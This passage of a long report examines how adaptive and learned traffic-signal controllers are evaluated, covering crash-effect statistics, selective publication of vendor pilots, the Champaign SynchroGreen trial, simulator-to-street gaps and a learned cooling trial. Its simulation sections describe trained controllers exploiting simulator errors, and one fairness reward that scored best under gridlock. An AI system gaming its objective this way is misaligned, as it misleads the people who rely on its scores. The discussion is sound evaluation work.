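|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.05 (0.97 to 1.12) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.17) |
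| Fatal and injury | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.03 (0.85 to 1.24) |
| Angle | 1.21 (1.03 to 1.38) | 1.24 (0.95 to 1.61) |
| Rear-end | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 0.94 (0.80 to 1.10) |

Empirical Bayes and full Bayes give similar estimates, but the full Bayes intervals are much wider, and the increase in angle crashes is significant only under empirical Bayes. FHWA prefers the full Bayes result and concludes that it shows no evidence of a change in angle crashes. That conclusion is too strong, because the best estimate is still an increase of more than a fifth. It would be more accurate to call the effect uncertain and worth watching.

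Field data alone can't show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows the true effect of the signals. Jin, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impacts of crash prediction models on quantifying safety effectiveness*, avoided this problem by testing several models at South Carolina junctions without adaptive signals. The true effect there is zero, so a good method should return an index close to 1. A full Bayes model that included traffic, layout, the year and the similarity of neighbouring junctions performed best. FHWA also cites comparative studies in which full Bayes did as well as empirical Bayes while using fewer sites.

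Jin and colleagues then applied their models to 65 adaptive junctions on six corridors and found fewer crashes than expected at most of them. U.S. DOT lists a similar result from South Carolina among the benefits of adaptive signals, with crashes falling on 9 of 11 corridors. The listing doesn't give the size of the fall or an uncertainty interval. If crashes on each corridor were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 9 of the 11 corridors would change in the same direction about 7 percent of the time.

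### Matched sites and comparison groups

Another approach is to match treated sites with similar untreated ones. The 2024 Pennsylvania study did this with propensity scores, which use a junction's traits to estimate its chance of getting adaptive signals. Comparing treated and untreated junctions with similar scores gave results that didn't differ significantly from the empirical Bayes ones, so an error in the safety performance function is less likely to explain the small increase in crashes. Neither method accounts for reasons for selection that aren't in the data.

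A plain comparison group doesn't require a safety performance function. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), a study of signal-monitoring software rather than adaptive control, paired each of six streets that use the software with a street that doesn't. Like the comparison roads used for delay, the streets without the software correct for general trends but not for regression to the mean.

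Evaluators can use empirical Bayes to correct for regression to the mean and a comparison group to correct for the trend. FHWA's *Road Safety Performance Associated with Improved Traffic Signal Design* did both with insurance claims and traffic volumes, and stressed that the comparison group should be a random sample. Comparison sites picked for their bad records will also improve by chance, which will make the new signals look less effective than they are.

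An evaluator can test any method by first running it on untreated junctions picked by the same rule as the treated ones. If the method yields a 10 percent reduction in crashes there, the same result at the treated junctions is little evidence that the new controllers prevented crashes.

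## Which sites are tested, reported and kept

Evaluators who correct for regression to the mean at every junction they study can still mislead a buyer, because they study only some of the junctions that get the system. Someone decides which roads get a pilot, which pilots lead to a published evaluation, and which systems stay on long enough to evaluate. Each of these decisions is more likely to exclude poor results than good ones.

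### Sites that suit the system

Measuring this kind of selection requires reliable results from many sites, which nobody has for traffic signals. The best evidence comes from electricity. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters in which the company Opower compared each household's energy use with its neighbours'. Opower had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The prediction was still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error given that the typical saving was about 2 percent, according to press reports.

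Each trial was sound, but the early sites were unusual. Utilities in environmentalist areas adopted the letters sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with the heaviest users, who responded most, and added other households later. A signal vendor that starts in cities with erratic traffic, good detectors and an enthusiastic engineer would get the same bias, even if it reported every result.

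### Ten pilots, three publications

Suppose a vendor runs ten pilots and measures gains of −5, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 13 percent. The average is 3 percent. If the vendor publishes only results above 5 percent, readers see three pilots with an average gain of 9 percent.

If the measured gains follow a bell curve, the published average will typically be

published mean = μ + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − μ) / σ

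Here μ is the true mean gain, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains and c is the cut-off for publication. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z. If the standard deviation is 3 points for true gains across sites and 4 points for measurement error, σ is 5. With μ at 3 and c at 5, z is 0.4 and the published mean is 8.3 percent. On average, the vendor publishes 3.4 of the ten results.

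The table adds an earlier step, in which the vendor picked the ten pilot roads from a larger group whose true gains averaged 1 percent.

| Roads | Average true gain | Average measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible roads | 1 | not measured |
| The ten pilots | 3 | 3 |
| The published pilots | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The published sites really are better than the other pilots, by 1.9 points. The other 3.4 points of the excess are lucky measurement error.

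Even if the true mean of the pilots were zero, the published mean would be 7.6 percent, so it is very weak evidence of whether the system works. The number of unpublished tests is more informative, because the vendor would publish on average only 1.6 results out of ten if the true mean were zero.

In its review of earlier evaluations, FHWA describes a project whose authors reported success while they were still collecting data, and it could find no follow-up. Favourable accounts can also outlast unfavourable ones. OPAC made most trips slower in its Reston pilot, according to the evaluation described earlier. But the literature review in *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) reports, citing other publications, that OPAC reduced delays and stops in Reston by 5 to 6 percent.

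Buyers as well as vendors have a reason to report success, since few agencies want to announce that an expensive purchase made traffic worse. According to USDOT's *Source References*, 71 percent of surveyed users thought adaptive systems outperformed conventional signals. Such a survey can easily miss agencies that have stopped using their adaptive systems. Users' opinions still have some value, because Elefteriadou and colleagues found that staff in Florida were more satisfied where travel times and queues had improved more.

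### Leaving out the failures

Elefteriadou and colleagues evaluated InSync or SynchroGreen on eight Florida corridors and reported an average travel time reduction of 9.36 percent. That average excludes Newberry Road in Gainesville, where trips became 22.7 percent longer in one direction and barely changed in the other, and the agency removed the system. The researchers disclose this exclusion, but someone writing a press release could easily quote only the average.

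The simple average of the published figures for the other seven corridors is a reduction of 8.6 percent, so the researchers may have weighted them. Including Newberry Road lowers the average reduction to 6.1 percent. Main-road queues at the junctions studied shortened by 15.6 percent on average without Newberry Road and by 11.1 percent with it. The smaller figures are more useful to a buyer, who can't know in advance whether the system will fail.

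Reports can also keep citing good results after an agency stops using the system. RHODES cut travel times by 14 percent in Pinellas County, Florida, but the county later discontinued it because operators found the settings difficult to change and support was inconsistent. The only figure federal evaluators had for the money RHODES saved also came from Pinellas.

A sensible rule for including sites can exclude failed installations. The Florida crash study that Kitali presented in a webinar for CMF Clearinghouse (2025) required at least two years of crash data before and after installation. This rule avoids short records, which are too noisy to be of much use, but it also excludes any junction where the agency switched the system off within two years.

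### Champaign: the first year and the last

The Illinois Department of Transportation paid for a long evaluation of SynchroGreen at six junctions on Neil Street in Champaign, and the university team published the poor results along with the good. Installation began in April 2015, and the vendor finished adjusting the system on 10 November. For the first-year study, the team filmed traffic in early December, usually for one day per junction, and compared it with data from 2013. The system was switched off in December 2016 for a second round of tuning and restarted on 3 April 2017. The final-year study compared April 2017 with the time-of-day plans used in February and March.

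Benekohal and colleagues rated each lane group (the lanes that serve a particular movement, such as northbound through traffic) on volume, delay and queue length combined. They rated 56 lane groups in both studies.

| Rating under SynchroGreen | 2015 compared with 2013 | April 2017 compared with February–March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 23 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 15 | 18 |
| Worse | 18 | 35 |

Part of this collapse comes from the rating method, under which a junction gets credit for handling more traffic without extra delay. In 2015, the team rated 14 of the 16 lane groups with significantly more traffic as better, but only 9 of the other 40. Delay had not improved overall, since across all 83 lane groups in the first-year study it rose significantly in 17 percent and fell in 11 percent.

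In 2017 the rating had the opposite effect. Traffic had fallen in 12 lane groups, and the team rated 11 of them worse. But the team also rated 24 of the other 44 worse, and delay rose significantly in 56 percent of lane groups and fell significantly in only 4 percent. Less traffic should have reduced delay, so the deterioration was probably real.

Test drives from a slightly different set of years help separate changes in the system from changes in the baseline. The table gives average trip times in seconds.

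| Direction and peak | Plans, 2014 | SynchroGreen, 2016 | Plans, 2017 | SynchroGreen, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound, morning (busier) | 153 | 185 | 150 | 195 |
| Southbound, morning | 172 | 165 | 145 | 187 |
| Southbound, evening (busier) | 176 | 224 | 167 | 219 |
| Northbound, evening | 184 | 180 | 185 | 174 |

In the busier direction, trips took 21 to 28 percent longer under SynchroGreen in the first comparison and about 30 percent longer in the second, so the system had slowed the main flow even before the second tuning. The largest change was in the southbound morning trips, where SynchroGreen went from saving 7 seconds to adding 42. Just over half of that change came from faster trips under the time-of-day plans, and the rest came from slower trips under SynchroGreen. The 2017 averages come from only 7 to 12 drives each, so the exact split is uncertain.

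The second tuning may have made some things worse. Benekohal and colleagues found that the system miscounted vehicles and gave green time to side streets by mistake. They suggested causes for 20 of the 35 lane groups that got worse but had no reasonable explanation for the other 15.

The system also responded poorly to heavy traffic on Kirby Avenue, a cross street that carries commuters home from the university. In the evening peak in April 2017, the green ended before the queue had cleared in 40 of 78 observed cycles. The time-of-day plans had done no better, with 29 of 58. But on one of those April evenings, the team examined video of 20 cycles in which the queue hadn't cleared, and in 14 of them Neil Street had unused green, which an adaptive system should reduce. The same happened around three concerts that month. SCOOT had done best with event crowds in Anaheim, so some adaptive systems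 may handle sudden surges better than others.

The state permanently switched off SynchroGreen on 5 May 2017, mainly because it was unsure how the system would perform if part of it failed. Benekohal and colleagues add that the old plans were close to the best possible for conventional coordination, which made them hard to beat.

Osorio and Benekohal give no separate crash result for the final year. They counted crashes only from May 2015 to October 2016, and the vendor was still adjusting the system for the first six of those 18 months. The junctions had 68 crashes, compared with an average of 67 per 18 months before. Crashes causing death or injury fell from an average of 18.5 to 12, while damage-only crashes rose from 48.5 to 56. The apparent safety benefit depends on six or seven crashes. Slower traffic probably doesn't explain it, because speeds fell most southbound in the evening, and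 southbound crashes didn't fall noticeably more than others.

If the evaluation had stopped after the first year, the published record for Neil Street would look favourable. Benekohal and colleagues first rated 51 percent of the 83 lane groups as better and later revised this to 41 percent, so the record would look even better to someone who had only the original report.

### How long a gain lasts

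The team recorded both sets of video from Champaign within about a month of the vendor's adjustments, so the footage shows how SynchroGreen performed when freshly tuned, not after years of ordinary maintenance.

A pilot can get a lot of help from the vendor. In 2015 the team gave the vendor results from five days of test drives so that it could improve the settings. For the second tuning, one of the vendor's engineers spent about five days on site and a senior engineer spent two. A pilot run this way measures the combined effect of the system and the engineers' attention. That attention probably matters, since the Florida sites where the vendor installed and first tuned the system performed better. US 17 in Deland, which the vendor supported well, had some of the largest savings in travel time.

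Drivers may also behave differently until they get used to the signals, although Tang and colleagues found no sign of this in Pennsylvania's crash records. It is more likely that staff will give the signals less attention once the pilot ends.

### Will the result transfer?

A gain measured in one city applies to another only to the extent that their roads are alike. Suppose a system cuts delay by 6 percent on roads with variable traffic and spare capacity, but increases delay by 1 percent on steady, saturated roads. If 80 percent of the pilot city's roads are of the first kind, the average gain is 4.6 percent. In a city where only 30 percent of roads are of that kind, the average gain is 1.1 percent. This reweighting works only if the gain for each type of road is the same in both cities. Allcott's predictions failed because that assumption did not hold, even though they used far better data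 than cities have.

In a survey by the National Academies, agencies gave daily and weekly fluctuations in traffic as their main reason for deploying adaptive systems.

Elefteriadou and colleagues recommend busy roads that are not oversaturated, with quiet side streets and few junctions. They also fitted a formula to the Florida results:

change in travel time = −0.455 + 0.0456 × (signals per mile) + 0.479 × (speed before / speed limit)

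If traffic moved at 60 percent of the speed limit before installation, the formula predicts travel times about 8 percent shorter with two signals per mile and 6 percent longer with five. It explains only 31 percent of the variation, and its 48 data points come from eight corridors. Newberry Road has 8.3 signals per mile and no other corridor has more than 4.5, so the warning about closely spaced signals probably depends heavily on the failure there. The speed term may partly reflect regression to the mean in the speeds measured before installation.

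On Newberry Road, the short distances between signals also interfered with detection. Network layout matters too, according to the National Academies, since some systems are better known for balancing traffic on a grid and others for adjusting signals along a corridor.

The choice of site can also change a cost-benefit estimate. FHWA estimated that the benefits of adaptive signals were 66 times their cost if crashes fell by 13.3 percent, as in its Virginia analysis, and 25 times if crashes didn't change. It called no change the worst outcome it had observed, although its best estimate for Florida was a 5 percent increase in crashes.

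### Why hand-picked pilots can still be useful

An early pilot may only need to show whether a system can work at all. It then makes sense to choose a promising road and let the vendor's best engineers tune the signals, because a failure on a badly chosen road with broken detectors reveals little about the system's design. Allcott similarly argues that an organisation that can't treat everyone at once, or isn't sure that a programme works, gets the most benefit for its money by starting with the people most likely to respond.

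Failure under favourable conditions is also strong evidence against a controller. SynchroGreen's poor results in Champaign, after two rounds of tuning, are stronger evidence than the same results from a neglected installation would be. Success on a hand-picked road justifies a wider test, but a city can't use it to predict results on its other roads.

### What a buyer should ask for

The most useful document is a list of every deployment, with each system's start and stop dates, baseline, and any evaluation. If a vendor has ten deployments and published gains averaging 9 percent from three, the overall average is 2.7 percent if the other seven gained nothing. A vendor may not be allowed to release a customer's data, but it can usually name the city so the buyer can ask the city directly.

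For its own pilot, the city should list all the roads it might equip and draw the pilot sites at random. It can exclude plainly unsuitable roads before the draw, but the result then applies only to the roads left on the list. The contract should state how many hours the vendor will spend on tuning, and the pilot should get no more tuning than the city will pay for later.

The city should also measure again after two years and keep every site in the average. A site that has gone back to its old signal plans counts as a gain of zero. If seven of ten sites still save 6 percent and the city has switched off the system at the other three, the average gain is 4.2 percent.

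## From simulation to the street

Simulation removes many of the selection problems of street pilots. Researchers can test a controller on any road for which they have a map and traffic counts, including unpromising ones, and no agency has to agree to host the test. But the traffic is artificial, so the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces real traffic's response to the lights.

### How a traffic simulator works

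Most research on learned controllers uses simulators that move each vehicle separately, typically in steps of a second or less. The researcher supplies a map of the lanes and a demand table, which gives the number of vehicles per hour from each entrance to each exit. The simulator releases vehicles at random times, in numbers that roughly match the table, and a car-following rule sets each one's speed.

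In SUMO, a widely used free simulator, the standard rule calculates the highest speed at which a driver could still stop safely if the car in front braked:

safe speed = u + (g − uτ) / ((u + v)/(2b) + τ)

Here u is the speed of the car in front, v is the driver's speed, g is the gap between the cars, b is how hard drivers brake, and τ is the time gap they like to keep. The car moves at the safe speed unless the speed limit or its acceleration holds it lower, and the simulator subtracts a small random amount because people drive imperfectly. Suppose both cars are doing 10 metres a second, 12 metres apart, and b is 4.5. With τ at 1 second, the safe speed is 10.6 metres a second and the driver speeds up slightly. With τ at 1.5 seconds, it is 9.2 and the driver brakes.

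Calibration means adjusting such settings until the simulated traffic matches measurements from the street. Engineers often check hourly counts with the GEH statistic:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

The GEH statistic, √(2(M − C)²/(M + C)), compares a simulated hourly traffic count M with the real count C. A simulated count of 550 against a real count of 500 gives 2.2, and engineers commonly accept values below 5. This is a weak check on a road with spare capacity, because nearly every car that enters during the hour also leaves, however its driver behaves. A simulator can therefore match every count and still produce the wrong queues and delays.

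### How training exploits the simulator's errors

Training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator, and some behaviour scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose real drivers take 2 seconds to get moving when the light turns green, but simulated ones start at once. A controller that gives 10-second greens loses a fifth of each green on the street but nothing in the simulator. With 40-second greens, it would lose only a twentieth on the street. Because the simulator leaves out this lost time, training will favour switching too often.

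Simulator errors distort the existing plan's score less than the learned controller's. Nobody chose the city's plan for its score in this simulator, so it has no particular tendency to benefit from the simulator's mistakes. The learned controller was the best of thousands of versions tried there, so its score is likely to be too high, just as the best of ten pilot trials looks better than it is. An engineer who optimises a fixed plan in the same simulator has this problem too, but can exploit fewer errors because the plan has only a few settings to adjust.

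### Four gaps between simulator and street

For their benchmark, Sim2Signal, Al Rafi and colleagues divide the simulation-to-field gap into four parts:

- The observation gap is the difference between what the detectors report and what is on the road. A video detector covers roughly the last 60 metres before the stop line, which is room for about eight stopped cars, so a queue of 20 may look like a queue of eight. Detectors also fail. In one seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors, a quarter reported nothing at all.
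- The action gap is the difference between the command and what the lights do. If a junction displays a countdown to drivers, the lights can't change until it runs out. Minimum greens and fixed phase sequences can also block a command.
- The transition gap is the difference in how traffic responds. In snow, drivers pull away slowly, and fewer of them get through each green.
- The reward gap is the difference between the goal in training and what the city wants. A city may care about exhaust fumes and near-crashes, while the simulator used for training models neither.

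The researchers ran into the reward gap themselves. Their first measure of fairness compared how many vehicles from each approach had passed through the junction, and counted a small difference as fair. A controller that gridlocked the junction scored better than one that was actually fair, because traffic was not moving on any approach. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

### What Sim2Signal found

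The benchmark trains each controller in one simulator, CityFlow, and then runs it in another, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. Al Rafi and colleagues modelled ten networks of 1 to 16 signals in Arizona, Germany and China. They tuned the vehicle parameters until the two simulators gave similar travel times, then introduced gaps between them one at a time, in 33 settings. They tested 18 remedies on two learned controllers, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and PressLight (which builds on max-pressure).

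The table gives average travel times in seconds at a single junction in Tempe, Arizona, for DQN. The "best remedy" is the one that did best in that row. The fixed plan gives every phase 30 seconds.

| Condition in the second simulator | DQN, no remedy | DQN, best remedy | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 151 | not applicable | 198 |
| Very noisy vehicle counts | 227 | 160 | 198 |
| Detectors cover only the last 20 metres | 665 | 153 | 198 |
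| Each detector has a 50 percent chance of failing | 155 | 233 | 198 |
| Commands take effect 20 seconds late | 516 | 167 | 198 |
| Phases must follow a fixed order | 198 | 179 | 198 |
| Snow | 1,179 | 214 | 221 |

With no gap, DQN beats the fixed plan by 24 percent. When DQN's commands arrive 20 seconds late, trips take more than two and a half times as long as under the plan, which runs on its own clock and so avoids the delay. The plan is crude and an engineer could easily improve it, but without a remedy, DQN still loses to it in four of the six rows with a gap.

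Delayed commands did the most damage overall. In the published tables, they increased DQN's travel time by a median of 466 seconds, or nearly eight minutes, across the ten networks and four lengths of delay. The median increase was 322 seconds when detectors covered a shorter stretch of road, 102 with noisy counts, 76 with changed driving behaviour and 69 with failed detectors. Max-pressure, which involves no training, also did very badly with delays, so learning isn't the only cause. Any rule that responds to the present queue will go wrong if its response arrives after the queue has changed.

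Delay was also the easiest gap to repair. A method called Delayed-Q predicts what the traffic will look like when the command takes effect and chooses the phase for that moment. It cut DQN's median increase from 466 seconds to 60, and in all 80 delay tests, which covered both controllers, it beat the unmodified version. Training under the same delay without predicting the traffic helped far less. For forbidden phase changes, training the controller on varied sets of rules helped, as did blocking illegal commands before they reached the lights.

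No remedy for the other gaps was as dependable. Domain randomisation, a popular method, varies the simulator's settings so that the controller trains under many conditions. With noisy counts at a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, it cut DQN's loss from 989 seconds to 24, but at a quiet junction in Ingolstadt, with less noise, it raised the loss from 9 seconds to 78. In some settings, every remedy made the controller worse.

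### How far to trust these results

The benchmark's "real" world is a second simulator, and tuning the two to agree doesn't show that either resembles a street. The settings used to make them agree leave half a metre between stopped cars and a one-second time gap between moving ones. With those settings, a lane at full speed could carry about 2,650 vehicles an hour, compared with about 1,750 in the mildest of the four changed-driving settings. The increase of 76 seconds therefore partly reflects the generous lane capacity in the original settings.

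Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that every kind of gap made performance worse, which is true of each kind overall but not of every setting. At the Ingolstadt junction, PressLight was 7.7 seconds slower in the second simulator with no gap, but only 4.5 seconds slower when detection was limited to 100 metres.

Each result also comes from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In simulated rain at one Bullhead City junction, trips took 2,147 seconds under DQN and 141 under PressLight. The gap could reflect a real difference between the methods or one unlucky training run. At four of the five single junctions, DQN's loss was the same whether each detector had a 5 or a 20 percent chance of failing, presumably because the same detectors had failed in both tests. The surprisingly good result in Tempe with a 50 percent chance of failure may also depend on which detectors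 happened to keep working.

The scoring is generous to most of the remedies because the benchmark evaluates up to 100 episodes in the second simulator and averages the five best checkpoints. Each episode is an hour of traffic, and a city can't test trial versions on its drivers for 100 hours and report only the best five.

For these reasons, the exact figures in seconds are unreliable forecasts for any street. The large reversals still matter because they show that a controller can easily beat a baseline in training conditions, then do much worse than that baseline after one plausible change.

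### When the traffic differs from the training traffic

Demand can change too, even if the detectors, lights and drivers behave as they did in training. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They invented a four-way junction with eight phases and no right turns, and trained two versions of a controller in SUMO. One learned from demand pattern A alone, and the other from patterns A, B and C. The baseline was the optimised actuated signal described earlier.

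On pattern A, both versions beat the baseline on all eight movements. The gains were 11 to 14 percent for through traffic on the main road and 28 to 32 percent for through traffic on the side street. The researchers then tested patterns that neither version had been trained on. Pattern D differed most from A, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 means that two demand tables are identical. On D, the version trained only on A did worse than the actuated signal for eastbound through and left-turning traffic. On pattern E, at 0.22 from A, it still beat the baseline on most movements.

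The version trained on three patterns performed much better. According to the abstract, it consistently outperformed the baseline, but on pattern D it slightly increased delay for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, and on pattern E it did worse than the baseline on westbound through traffic. The added delay on the left turns follows from the reward, which adds up delay over all vehicles and so gives little weight to movements that few vehicles use.

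Varied training helps partly because new traffic is more likely to be close to at least one of the training patterns. Pattern D was 0.60 away from the single training pattern but only 0.35 away from B, the closest of the three patterns in the varied training. A city with years of detector records could train a controller on hundreds of real days and test it on the days that least resemble them.

The test also put the single-pattern version at a disadvantage, because Kwesiga and colleagues recalculated the baseline's timings for pattern D but did not retrain the controller. On the street, the actuated signal's timings would often be out of date as well. However, they chose demand from about half the junction's capacity to slightly above full capacity, because they expected little difference between the controllers outside that range. The gain would probably be smaller if averaged over 24 hours.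 They also left SUMO's driving settings uncalibrated and assumed perfect counts in every lane.

Smaller changes in demand seem easier to handle. In the Kuwait study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the gains persisted when demand rose or fell by 15 percent and when a controller trained on weekday traffic ran on weekend traffic.

### Simulated gains beside field gains

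The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) compares the city's own signal plan with a learned controller that takes account of congestion several junctions upstream. The researchers modeled 12 signals along Sheppard Avenue and calibrated the demand with public traffic counts. In the simulation, vehicles spent a total of 1,878 hours in traffic under the learned controller, compared with 2,303 under the city's plan, a reduction of 18.5 percent. The headline figure is "up to 19 percent".

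"Virtual" queue time also fell, from 202 hours to 1.8. In traffic simulators, a virtual queue usually consists of vehicles that can't enter the modelled roads because the entrances are full. If the total includes their waiting time, this drop accounts for nearly half of the 425 hours saved. An observer could check whether queues on Sheppard Avenue back up that far under the present plan. If they don't, the simulated demand is too high or the simulated roads carry too little traffic, and the city's plan looks worse than it is.

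Toronto's figure has no accompanying field result. Traffic-R1, a language model that reads a text description of the queues and picks the next phase, has both simulation and field results. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained it first on 3,000 traffic situations with actions that human experts had approved, and then on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. They tested it without retraining in the CityFlow simulator, on road networks from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel time was 21 to 44 percent shorter than under fixed-time control, but only 1.5 to 7 percent shorter than under max-pressure.

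The street test covered ten junctions in a Chinese city that the researchers don't name, which 55,000 drivers pass through each day. Over six weeks, they compared Traffic-R1 with manual control by the city's operators:

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3 percent |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4 percent |
| Operators' working hours | more than 2 | more than 0.5 | about 75 percent |

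Zou and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract they published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They report that average queues fell by more than 5 percent and that operators' workload halved.

The simulated gain of 21 to 44 percent and the street gain of 9 percent are not directly comparable. The simulations measured travel time against a fixed plan, while the street test measured queues against human operators, in a different place. Human operators may be much harder to beat than a fixed plan. The street result is still useful because the city had been using manual control, and the saved labour may be worth more to it than the shorter queues. But the results table gives no margin of error, and nobody outside the project can check the figures against other traffic data while the city is anonymous. The controller only narrowly beat max-pressure in simulation, so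 it is also unclear how much of the 9 percent a simple rule would have achieved.

In the same simulations, some of the other learned controllers did poorly on a network they had not been trained on. Zou and colleagues trained five of them on the 16-junction grid and tested them on the simulated Jinan network. On the first of three sets of Jinan traffic, three of the five had longer travel times than the fixed plan. Such controllers beat the traditional methods when they were trained on the test networks instead. The simulator was the same throughout, so the loss came entirely from the change of roads and traffic.

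Conventional timings can also need correcting on the street after simulation, as the fixed plans for the Pacific Coast Highway did. The cases are too few, and their measures too different, to justify cutting every simulated gain by a standard amount, such as half.

### What simulation does better than the street

A simulator can test two controllers on exactly the same cars, arriving at the same seconds, whereas a street test has to run them on different days. Where traffic varies so much that a street test needs 16 days per controller, a simulation would need only about a tenth as many if the two controllers' results on the same day had a correlation of 0.9. More runs reduce only random error, though, and don't correct errors caused by simulating driving behaviour wrongly.

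Simulation also allows tests of events too rare to wait for. Zou and colleagues made 5 percent of the vehicles in one simulation emergency vehicles, far more than on a normal street. The emergency vehicles' average travel time was 216 seconds under Traffic-R1 and 288 under max-pressure. The researchers also gave Traffic-R1 written descriptions of 200 incidents, such as crashes, which a single city might need years to collect in a live trial. In 85 percent of cases, it chose the action that traffic managers had taken. A larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 93 percent. Matching the managers doesn't prove that the action was the best one.

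In simulation, a controller can learn without hurting or delaying real drivers. Kwesiga and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 simulated hours, or about seven months of continuous traffic. A cheap simulation can also save a city from a pointless trial. If a learned controller can't outperform a well-tuned actuated signal with perfect detectors and familiar traffic, there is little reason to expect it to do so on the street.

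### Steps before a live trial

A city can test for the four gaps in stages, starting with the simulator. The usual check is to calibrate it on some days and predict others, for example by fitting its settings to ten weekdays and comparing simulated queues and travel times with those measured on five more. This catches settings that fit only the days used to choose them. It doesn't show whether the simulator predicts the effect of new timings, because the same signal plan ran on all 15 days.

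A past retiming gives a better test of the simulator. Suppose the city retimed a junction last year and measured delay before and after. An engineer calibrates the simulator with only the "before" data, then enters the new timings. If the simulator predicts that delay will fall from 60 seconds to 48, but the measured delay fell to 54, the simulator predicted twice the true gain. This test can't reveal every error that a learned controller might exploit, but a simulator that fails it shouldn't be the basis for a purchase.

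Next, engineers put the real signal controller in the loop by connecting it to the simulator, which sends it artificial detector signals and moves the simulated traffic according to the lights the controller displays. The learned controller has to send its commands through this hardware, which enforces minimum greens, pedestrian crossing times and forbidden changes. This is a good test for the action gap. It might also have exposed the fault in the controller on the Pacific Coast Highway that did not apply its maximum green. The drivers are still simulated, so the test provides no evidence about the transition gap.

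In shadow running, the learned controller receives live detector readings from the junction and records what it would do, while the existing system keeps control of the lights. This tests the observation gap under real conditions. After a few weeks, engineers know how often detectors drop out, whether the readings resemble those used in training, and how often the controller selects an illegal action or responds too late.

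Shadow running can't measure a gain, because the learned controller's choices are never carried out. Suppose the learned controller would have given green to northbound traffic at 8:00, but the existing system gave it to eastbound traffic. At 8:01, the detectors measure the queues that the existing system's choice produced, not the queues that the learned controller's choice would have left. A vendor that quotes a percentage gain from shadow running must have estimated the unobserved queues with a model, so the figure is another simulated gain.

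Only a live trial tests all four gaps together. It can start at one junction in quiet hours, when it is safest to find faults, with staff watching and an automatic return to the old plan if a queue reaches the next junction or the controller stops responding. The system should also log which controller is running the signals at all times, to catch dropouts like SCOOT's in Anaheim. Because quiet hours are the worst time to estimate a gain, the trial should then move to peak hours, in a randomised switchback, before anyone reports a percentage improvement.

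The city should record the simulator's forecast before the switchback begins. If the forecast gain is 15 percent and the measured gain is 6 percent, the city learns how far off the simulator was as well as how well the controller performed. It can take that error into account when the vendor presents a simulated gain for the next 20 junctions.

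## Learned systems outside traffic signals

A large building's cooling plant usually runs on rules that an engineer wrote in advance, much like signal timings. The rules set when each chiller, pump and cooling tower switches on and its target temperature. The best settings change with the weather and the number of people inside, so one set of rules is rarely right all year.

Google used its own AI to control cooling in its data centres before trying learned control elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have been a conventional one that plans ahead with a model. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) states that the data centres used an algorithm similar to the one in the paper. That supports the claim that the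 controller learned, but it doesn't show how much energy Google saved. The same team's trial in two commercial buildings is much better evidence, because the paper describes the comparison in detail.

### Cooling two buildings

One site was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both already used a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-management company whose staff co-wrote the paper. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, so the baseline was the retuned controller rather than the controller as it had been running before.

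The learned controller and the rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it stayed within the building managers' limits about as well as the rules did.

This design is stronger than that of most traffic studies. The controllers alternated daily, so each ran on every weekday over the course of the trial. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover to limit carry-over. With about 45 days per controller, a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent saving even if energy use varied by 15 percent from day to day, provided the days were independent.

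The researchers also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. Suppose the cooling system uses 200 kilowatts in mild hours and 500 in hot ones under the rules, and 180 and 475 under the learned controller. If 60 percent of the learned controller's hours are mild, but only 40 percent of the rules' hours are, average power is 298 kilowatts under the learned controller and 380 under the rules, an apparent saving of 22 percent. Comparing similar hours shows savings of 10 percent in mild hours and 5 percent in hot ones.

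To get a single figure, Luo and colleagues weighted each group of hours by its length. If they averaged percentages, the result is probably a little too high, because the largest percentage savings came in cool, quiet hours, when a plant uses less energy. In the example, with equal numbers of mild and hot hours, the percentage savings average 7.5 percent, but total energy use falls by only 6.4 percent.

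The weakest point of the evidence is the season it covers. Results for one site run from 19 July to 1 November, and the learned controller saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high. A controller has few choices when a plant is near full capacity, just as it does at a saturated junction. A building where the weather is hot for most of the year might therefore save less than 9 percent.

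The controller also changed during the trial, because it retrained every day on all the data so far and engineers fixed software faults. The savings grew over time, but the researchers can't say how much of the growth came from learning, the fixes or cooler weather. Some carry-over may also remain, because walls and furniture can store heat for longer than two hours. If the learned controller left the buildings slightly warmer at a handover, the cooling system would have had to remove that heat the next day under the rules.

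### Savings borrowed from the next room

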